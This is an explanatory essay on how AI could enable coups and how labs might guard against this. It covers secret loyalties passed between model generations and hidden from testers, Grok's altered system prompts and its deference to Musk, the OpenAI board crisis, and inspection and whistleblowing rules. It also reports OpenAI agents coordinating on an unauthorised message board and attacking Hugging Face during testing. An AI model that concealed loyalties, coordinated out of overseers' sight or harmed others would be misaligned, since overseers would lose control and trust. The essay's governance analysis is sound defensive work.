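In Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson explained why coups currently need so many people. Plotters in an army often command only a small part of it. They seize radio stations and important buildings to convince each soldier that the others have accepted the new government, so that nobody wants to be the first to resist. Afterwards they still need other people to run the country. Davidson said one military government in Ghana became so unpopular that it handed power back.

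AI could remove that dependence. In the report's example, a lab makes an ordinary business decision to build an AI system that replaces senior engineers, and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. Later, someone in charge tells the system to do something legal that a decent engineer would refuse to do, such as building a hidden loyalty into the next model, and the system does it.

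A lab staffed by obedient AIs would lose the check that employees provide when they say no, resign or tell a journalist. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the threat worked because the company couldn't operate without them. They were defending their chief executive, so this check doesn't always favour oversight. But a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could ignore the human staff whichever side they took.

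An army could lose the same check. In another of the report's scenarios, robots replace soldiers during a crisis, and their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Davidson told Filan that it might be completely legal in the United States to make such robots follow the president's orders. Writing a better rule is hard because leaders have legitimate authority and a machine can't always tell whether an order is lawful. Commanders may also not want weapons that decide constitutional questions.

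### Secret loyalties

Forethought considers the head of an AI project the most likely person to give a model a secret loyalty, in roughly this way:

1. The chief executive replaces most of the lab's researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. On the chief executive's orders, those systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the same person.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor and helps to hide it from testers.
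4. Governments and armies buy the models, which behave normally until the chief executive gives the signal.

Human researchers would normally notice somebody tampering with a model's training, but few of them are left by the second step. Buyers would normally inspect a model before trusting it with weapons, but the loyalty could be several model generations old by then, and buyers may have less capable AI than the lab or no access to the training data.

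Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with only 10% of AI systems loyal to the plotters, if the other 90% are designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The loyal systems would act, nobody would stop them, and the coup would look as if it had already succeeded. A rule that AI systems must stay out of politics could therefore help the plotters.

The report did not claim that anyone could do this in 2025. Researchers had trained models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and tampering with a prominent model would have taken so much work that it would have been very difficult to hide. The report predicts that this will change as AI systems take over the research.

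The report suggests dividing a model's development among separate teams and having several people review all the code. A lab could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string computed from all its weights, and store it in several safe places. If anyone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. This wouldn't reveal a loyalty already in the model when the lab took the fingerprint, so the report also recommends audits for hidden objectives, which evaluators embedded in the labs might do. It insists that security must hold against even the most senior executives.

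### Exclusive access

A lab's caution can leave a few people with exclusive access to a powerful system. Suppose a lab builds a model that is extremely good at hacking and restricts it to a small group. The chief executive asks for unmonitored access, saying that monitoring slows the work or creates legal risks, and the staff find it hard to refuse. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer employees need the model for their jobs, until only the leaders can use it. If AI is also speeding up its own development, a lead of a few months over other labs may become enormous.

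The leaders could then use the model to outmanoeuvre their opponents, break into military computers or design weapons. Rivals and public officials with similar tools could normally resist them, but here nobody else has such tools, and outsiders may not even know the model exists.

One of the report's fictional characters, Dr Nathan Reeves, runs a government project to build superintelligence. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes every new system secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House. He starts out wanting to stop others from hijacking the technology, which is also why people favour a small trusted circle.

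The report's main remedy is to give several independent groups access, but each new user might misuse the system or let it be stolen. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of attempting something terrible. If only one person has access and nobody can stop them, the risk is 1%. With ten people, the chance that at least one makes an attempt is 9.6%. If the others stop 95% of attempts, the risk that one succeeds falls to about 0.5%, but if they stop only half, it is 4.8%. Sharing access is safer in this example only if the others can stop at least about nine attempts in ten.

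How widely to share a capability therefore depends on whether it helps defenders as much as attackers. The report proposes sharing strategic advice widely and giving hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems. Several government bodies would supervise weapons research, but few people would have access to the research.

### Hackers, governments and other objections

One reader of the report was equally afraid of hackers. This reader argued that even if the group in charge is small and trusted, many more people outside the lab may have the skill to break in. A hacker who impersonated a trusted person or secretly altered the training code could stage the same kind of coup.

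Forethought also recommends strong computer security, but it ranks senior executives as a greater threat than hackers because they may already have the permissions a hacker would need to steal. No data exist to settle the ranking, but it may not matter much in practice, since two-person approval guards against both executives and hackers if it also applies to the chief executive.

Another objection, which Hadshar acknowledged in an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, is that restraining companies may strengthen governments. A well-meaning company might secretly arrange to disable its models if officials used them to seize power, and an audit that found secret loyalties would remove this safeguard too. Judge Gregory Katsas had a similar possibility in mind when he accepted the Pentagon's concern that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. Government oversight could prevent a coup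 by a company but make it easier for officials to stage one. The report proposes involving legislators, courts and outside auditors as well as the executive, so that no single overseer takes over the power it is supposed to check.

Warnings about coups might encourage them. One reader imagined leaders responding to the danger by installing allies at the labs, so that anyone who seized power would be on their side. Another thought a human coup might be less bad than AI systems seizing power for themselves, since the winner could end the domestic race to build AI. Others replied that the race between countries would continue. Someone staging a coup with AI would also have to trust it with great power while few humans supervised it, and a system with its own goals could then take over.

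The report's scenarios are invented and assume that governments and armies will hand over critical work to machines, so they are weak evidence about how likely a coup is. They are more useful for testing proposed security measures, because they show who could no longer object if a measure were adopted.

### Who gets Mythos?

Restricted access became a practical issue in April 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for public release. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar models.

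One writer on AI governance thought that giving defenders a head start was a useful precedent. If a model can do the hacking, a group that wants to disrupt a country at a critical moment needs fewer skilled accomplices. A head start for defenders makes such a plot harder and builds working relationships that could help in an emergency.

The same writer worried that a private company had decided which infrastructure deserved protection and which organisations to trust, without any agreed criteria. A country that needs an American company's permission to defend its own networks is not fully sovereign over them. Control over access also gives plotters a reason to pressure or infiltrate Anthropic.

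Anthropic's caution was reasonable, because releasing Mythos to everyone would have ended exclusive access but also given the model to criminals. But a company can keep a model from criminals without being the only one to decide who uses it. Anthropic could have published its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to someone else. American officials later stopped it from expanding access, which ended its sole control, but they hadn't published criteria either.

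### What happened to Grok

People have changed widely used AI systems without permission. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. The line was an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed it.

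At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's instructions again. Grok started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Musk had often made similar claims, which South Africa's government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee and admitted that the change had bypassed its review process.

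xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without a review. It also planned a team to watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The researcher DiResta suspected that publishing the prompts might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". An owner who can end the publication can probably end the review too, so these measures protect better against a rogue employee than against Musk.

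If xAI's account is right, one person could change what Grok told its users, and the company's review failed twice in about three months. Outsiders noticed both changes quickly because the February instruction was in text anyone could read and the May one made Grok behave absurdly. A more careful person could have made a subtle change outside the published prompt, and it might have lasted much longer.

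Neither incident proves that Musk ordered anything. Both changes suited him, which made people suspicious, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok has often contradicted his politics, including on immigration. The incidents also don't show the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A loyalty trained into the weights is much harder to find and remove than a bad line in a system prompt, which anyone with permission can read and delete.

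In July 2025, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts on a subject before giving its opinion. It did so the first time the programmer Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked it for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI explained that when users asked for Grok's opinion, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. The company hadn't officially told it to do this. xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from "independent analysis", and The Decoder reports that the company was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

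If xAI's explanation is right, nobody broke a rule, so a better review of prompt changes wouldn't have caught the problem. A model can apparently learn to defer to its owner without anyone asking it to. Still, Willison could see the searches, and looking up Musk's opinion is very different from secretly carrying out his orders.

### Powerful chief executives and extreme results

Ordinary companies provide broader evidence about what happens when one person has a lot of power. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira (2005) studied 336 Fortune 500 companies from 1992 to 1999. They measured a chief executive's power by whether that person had founded the company, was the only executive on its board, and also held the titles of chair and president. They compared how much the companies' results varied, using share returns and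 both profits and market value relative to assets.

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira found that companies with more powerful chief executives had more variable share returns. Their explanation is that when several people have to agree, their errors partly cancel out and the company makes fewer extreme decisions. Companies with powerful chief executives were among the best performers as well as the worst, so the study doesn't show that powerful leaders are bad for investors on average.

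To see how large this effect could be, suppose executives estimate how dangerous a model is, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A lone leader underestimates the danger by more than two units 2.3% of the time. The average of five independent estimates is too low by that much about four times in a million. But if half the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, such as the same misleading test, averaging helps less, and the five-person average is too low by that much about 0.5% of the time.

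The study can't prove that powerful leaders caused the variation, since founders may be more likely to remain in charge of companies in unpredictable industries. Large companies in the 1990s also differ from AI labs. But if the result carries over, labs have more reason to worry about it than investors do. An investor with shares in 50 companies can offset heavy losses at one with gains at another, but nobody can offset an AI catastrophe that way.

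### What strong leaders can do

Results vary when one leader has control, and some are very good. Some good decisions need a leader whom others can't easily overrule. One leader can also act faster. For example, if a model starts breaking into other companies' computers at three in the morning, one person with authority can order a shutdown before a committee can meet. The need for a fast shutdown doesn't justify letting the same person release a model alone.

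A leader can also be more consistent than a committee. Suppose three directors vote by majority on three connected questions:

| | Is this model dangerous? | Should the lab withhold dangerous models? | Should it withhold this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the board has decided that the model is dangerous, that the lab should withhold dangerous models, and that it should release this one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A single leader can apply a principle consistently, even when the result is unpopular. A board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the final question, but then its staff may not know which principle to apply next time.

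For AI safety, the most important advantage of secure control is that it lets a leader refuse profitable but harmful work. A chief executive who depends on investors' approval may find it very hard to turn down a large contract, and a committee can keep compromising until little of its original limit remains. A leader with secure control can more easily accept a loss like the one Amodei risked when he refused the Pentagon's terms.

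Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had that security in 2010, because they held most of the shareholder votes. After hackers in China attacked the company and targeted the email accounts of human rights activists, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results, although this cost it much of its business there.

Page and Brin still had a majority of the votes in 2018, when journalists revealed that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. Only a few hundred employees had known about it. About 1,400 signed a letter of protest, and the following July Google told a Senate committee that it had ended the project. The same voting control that had protected the refusal in 2010 would also have protected the new search engine. Most of the staff could object only because somebody had leaked the plan.

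## Ways to hold leaders to account without letting attackers in

A lab can appoint people to check its leaders instead of relying on leaks, but an attacker can try to capture those people too. How much the attacker gains depends on the captured person's powers. Capturing a director, who can vote on who runs the company, gains the attacker more than capturing an inspector, who can only read its files and write a misleading report.

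### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, the six directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Three of them, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Any four directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no vote.

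Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023 and nobody replaced them, so a majority took four votes instead of five. The vacancies helped Altman's critics and would have helped an attacker in the same way.

At the three outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

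Toner said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever thought the paper was a strange one for an OpenAI director to write, and at one point supported asking her to leave.

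On Friday 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she then heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Microsoft soon announced that it had hired both of them, and almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow. Sutskever also signed it. Fortune (2026) reports that he testified he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner said a company lawyer told her she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*).

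Four days after the dismissal, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board.

### Why a legal power failed

Nobody had overruled the directors. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three held a majority of the four remaining seats and could have refused to reinstate Altman. But they might have been left with hardly any employees, because Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and computing power. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

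A board can therefore dismiss a leader effectively only if the company can carry on without them. OpenAI's directors had done little to prepare for that before dismissing Altman. They hadn't warned Microsoft or the staff, and Murati, their interim chief executive, soon joined the campaign for his return. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He hadn't checked several of the memo's claims with the people it named, and said he hadn't thought to.

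A slower investigation would have been fairer to Altman, but it would also have given him time to organise his supporters. Outside directors who suspect a chief executive of misleading them often face this choice, because most of their information comes through the chief executive. They can ask around and risk warning the person they suspect, or act on evidence they haven't checked.

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Those findings are compatible, because directors may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust without proving misconduct. The lawyers also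 found that the old board had acted too quickly and hadn't given Altman a chance to answer its concerns.

The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the settlement that reinstated him, so they weren't obviously neutral, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

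More evidence came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive the board (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*). But Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict didn't settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

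One of the disputes should have been easy to resolve. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Sutskever made a similar accusation in his memo, but admitted under questioning that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. A company should have a written record of whether a model was reviewed or cleared to skip review, and the directors needed a way to read it without going through Altman.

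### Had the directors hijacked the company?

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the dismissal on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". In his view, a movement worried about AI had gained board seats and used them against the company. The Daily Beast also attributed the dismissal to effective altruism. An OpenAI spokesman had denied that any of the directors were effective altruists, but Toner had worked for a large funder of the movement, and McCauley sat on the board of one of its main charities.

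Sutskever's 2025 testimony gave critics better evidence. He said that the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever opposed the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. He didn't know which side had suggested it, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. An employee who learned of that call could reasonably have feared that a competitor was taking over.

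Toner also told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, which must have alarmed people whose jobs were at stake. But the nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and its charter included a promise to stop competing if a safety-minded rival came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Its directors had to be able to imagine a situation in which the business should close. Sutskever could also imagine one, though he thought OpenAI was nowhere near it.

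Toner replied to the critics that the directors had wanted to supervise the company effectively, not slow it down. WilmerHale's findings support her, since the firm concluded that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor and Summers later used those findings to defend OpenAI in *The Economist*. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that they were answering a claim the old directors hadn't made. The findings also weaken Khosla's argument, because it is hard to blame a movement's fear of AI for a dismissal that wasn't about safety.

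The directors held their seats legally and were trying to do their job of supervising the chief executive, so "hijacking" is a poor description of the dismissal. They also needed the votes of Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI, and D'Angelo, who stayed on the board after the settlement. The proposed merger is harder to defend, though it might have served the mission. But because the directors hadn't explained themselves, staff in November 2023 had no way to tell whether they were honest or captured. A few documented examples would have made it easier for staff to support an honest dismissal or recognise a hostile one.

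### What OpenAI's foundation controls now

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring in October 2025. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company promised that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would appoint every director of the commercial company and be able to remove them. It also promised that those directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security.

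The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the commercial company, but he can attend its board meetings and see what its directors see. This helps prevent the directors from shutting him out, but a chief executive could still keep information from the whole board, as the 2023 directors said Altman had done.

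Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, called this encouraging but pointed out that OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee stepped in.

Under OpenAI's published rules, an internal group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee can intervene, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff. They could get staff through the agreement with California, which requires the company to provide the people and research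 access that the foundation reasonably needs and gives the foundation's board the final say if the two disagree.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why staff would help. OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board since May 2026. On 27 June, employees investigating suspicious activity connected it to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The attack came the following month. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. It isn't public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to stop a release couldn't have prevented the damage, because the models did it during testing.

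The foundation is also less separate from the company than it looks. Until September 2026, Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delays is some evidence that it now does.

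Overlap between boards also weakens the protection against attackers. Suppose two boards of five must each approve a decision by majority, and an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each director. If the boards have no members in common, the chance of capturing both majorities is about 0.007%. If the same five people sit on both, it is 0.86%, the same as with one board.

Delaware gave the OpenAI foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the commercial board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2026 the foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends commercial board meetings without a vote. That appears to meet Delaware's condition, but the foundation's other directors still seem to serve on both boards.

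An attacker who captured Kolter's committee could delay OpenAI's models, as a competitor might want, or let dangerous ones through. They couldn't sell the company or change its mission. Capturing most of the foundation's board would give them far more power, because the board chooses all the company's directors. The foundation has to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a sale or a change of mission, which would give officials time to go to court, but it wouldn't have to give that notice if it replaced the directors one by one.

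### Inspectors who can't give orders

Anthropic has no equivalent of Kolter's committee. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, but Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic has, however, opened itself to outside evaluators, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving METR staff nearly the same access as employees. A month later OpenAI described its own arrangement with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

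| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information |
| Delay | Anthropic can't veto publication | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its own findings and can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Each organisation publishes independently |

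The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team has Anthropic laptops and desks, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. The company may remove information such as customers' data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture from METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

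Anthropic's terms look better for finding unexpected problems, because METR can follow a lead from one team to the next. If OpenAI's assessors find something outside their agreed scope, they may have to ask the company's permission to pursue it. "Confidential information" could also cover nearly anything inside a lab. But OpenAI has four organisations with different skills instead of one small team. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies how models work internally, so both might help find a secret loyalty.

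An inspector who can see everything but can't give orders adds oversight without adding anyone who can control the lab. In the earlier committee model, the number of voters stays the same and inspectors have no veto, so it becomes no easier to seize control or block a decision.

Giving inspectors access to secrets does raise the risk of leaks. If 50 employees can see the most valuable secrets and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking, adding six equally trustworthy inspectors raises the overall risk from 4.9% to 5.4%. If each inspector were ten times as likely to leak, perhaps because spies had targeted them, the overall risk would be 10.4%. A lab can reduce this risk by making inspectors read sensitive files on its own machines and by logging what they open, as it would for staff.

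A captured inspector could also do harm by inventing a scandal just before a share sale or staying silent about a real problem. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each of four inspecting organisations, there is a 34% chance that at least one can be made to publish something false, but only a 0.01% chance that all four can be made to conceal the same problem. The second figure assumes that all four could have seen the problem. If each inspects a separate area, an attacker may need to silence only one.

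In early 2026, before METR moved into AI labs' offices, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it inspect their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could withhold information from the published report, but METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, nothing they removed was important to its conclusions. Readers can't see what was removed, but METR risks its reputation by making such a statement.

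Earlier in May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research. The second took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, and METR listed the differences. So inspection can change what a company tells the public, but it is harder to show that inspection has changed a decision about a model.

Someone else still has to act on what the inspectors find. This kind of access would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, because an inspector could have checked whether the disputed model had skipped its safety review. A lab that wants its directors to have that help should let inspectors report to them privately, without the chief executive choosing what to pass on.

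### Employees who speak up

Employees see more of what happens inside a lab than any inspector does, but reporting it is riskier for them. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline after the WilmerHale review. Two months later, Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The company said it had never taken anyone's shares.

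California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable AI models from punishing or silencing certain employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law's other rules. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and regularly tell their directors what is reported through it.

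The main gap is that these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who notices a colleague tampering with training data. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but much of what could go wrong at an AI lab is legal.

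European Union law is broader. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. If someone is penalised after making a report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The directive probably does little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

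Neither law lets an employee stop a project. Their value depends on somebody knowing about the problem and being willing to report it. Suppose 20 people know that a team skipped a safety test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 10%, the total rises to 88%. But if the lab lets only five people know, the total is 41% even with the protection. This is the same formula used for leaks, and it is probably optimistic here, because colleagues who share a goal may all stay silent for the same reason.

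An infiltrator could use a whistleblowing channel to pass on secrets or to accuse an honest colleague. SB 53 limits the first danger by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the public, so it doesn't protect a spy who sends model designs to a newspaper. The investigator has to guard against false accusations, and shouldn't be the accused or someone who wants the accused's job. Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often employees use these channels.

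### Reporting incidents

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office sees only what the company reports, and can't order the company to shut down a model. In the EU, companies that follow the AI Act's code of practice promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the Commission's AI Office within five days. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale.

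California's definition leaves out much of what a lab under attack would want others to know. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a government steals a model and quietly keeps it for two years, the theft may never appear in a Californian report, and a report made after the weights have hurt someone comes too late to warn other labs.

Deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident also don't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agents had been communicating for about two months before the attack, and the victim raised the alarm. A rule letting victims and inspectors report directly would have helped more in that case than a shorter deadline.

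A collection of incident reports would interest attackers, because it describes weaknesses that companies may not have fixed. Partly for this reason, California exempts the reports from its public records law. The office publishes anonymised summaries instead, starting in 2027. The officials who read the originals become another small group worth infiltrating, although they can't change anything inside a lab.

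### Rules for who may change a model

After the unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, xAI published the instructions. A lab could also publish its rules for changing them. It might announce that any change to a released model needs approval from one person in the product team and one in the safety team, and that no executive can waive this. Customers would then know what counts as a violation, and inspectors could compare the rule with the log of changes.

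An attacker could learn from the published rule how many people to capture, but an infiltrator inside the lab would soon find that out anyway. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that a good system stays secure when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. The lab can similarly publish the roles and the number of approvals required without naming the people.

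A company can also rewrite its own rules. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI's main safety framework dates from April 2025 and still doesn't mention the foundation or its committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. This second framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and it mostly covers publicly released models, while the older one also covers models used inside the company.

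SB 53 may have encouraged companies to promise less, because it lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. A law could avoid this incentive by setting a minimum for what the rules must cover, including who can change a model and whether the chief executive needs a second approval. The fine is also tiny for a company that investors valued at $852 billion.

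### Overseers chosen by the company

OpenAI's committee hired WilmerHale, the foundation's board chooses the members of its safety committee, and Anthropic invited METR. Critics of all three can fairly ask whether the reviewers will be tough on whoever selected them.

SE Gyges, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks METR won't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. In September 2026, after Amodei had promised to embed outside evaluators but before Anthropic published the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be considered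 unfit to audit it.

Anthropic replies that evaluators need expertise as well as independence, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Few people understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, and many of them know each other. The October terms also address part of the complaint about authority, since Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. Anthropic could still end METR's work there, but METR could disclose this publicly, and Anthropic would have to explain why.

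That would deter a company that cares about its reputation. It would be a weak defence against a leader who had decided to seize power, or who could show the inspectors less each month. Anthropic compared its scheme to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for public authorities, and a bank can't make them leave.

Experimental evidence suggests that how inspectors are chosen matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study of several hundred factories published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.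 An AI model is much harder to measure than factory pollution, so its auditors would have more room both to disagree honestly and to shade their findings to please a client.

If the government chose the inspectors, the company would no longer control them, but officials could abuse that power. In 2026 officials tried to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and inspectors who answered to those officials would have been well placed to find something to use against it. A rival could also influence an inspector. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so it is a part-owner of one of OpenAI's assessors.

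A better arrangement might be a fund that all the leading labs pay into, run by people whom no lab or president could dismiss alone. The fund would assign inspectors for fixed terms and move them between labs. Anyone who gained control of it could place spies in every lab, so each lab would need the right to reject individual inspectors. A lab would have to explain each rejection to someone outside the company who could overrule it, so that it couldn't turn away every competent inspector.
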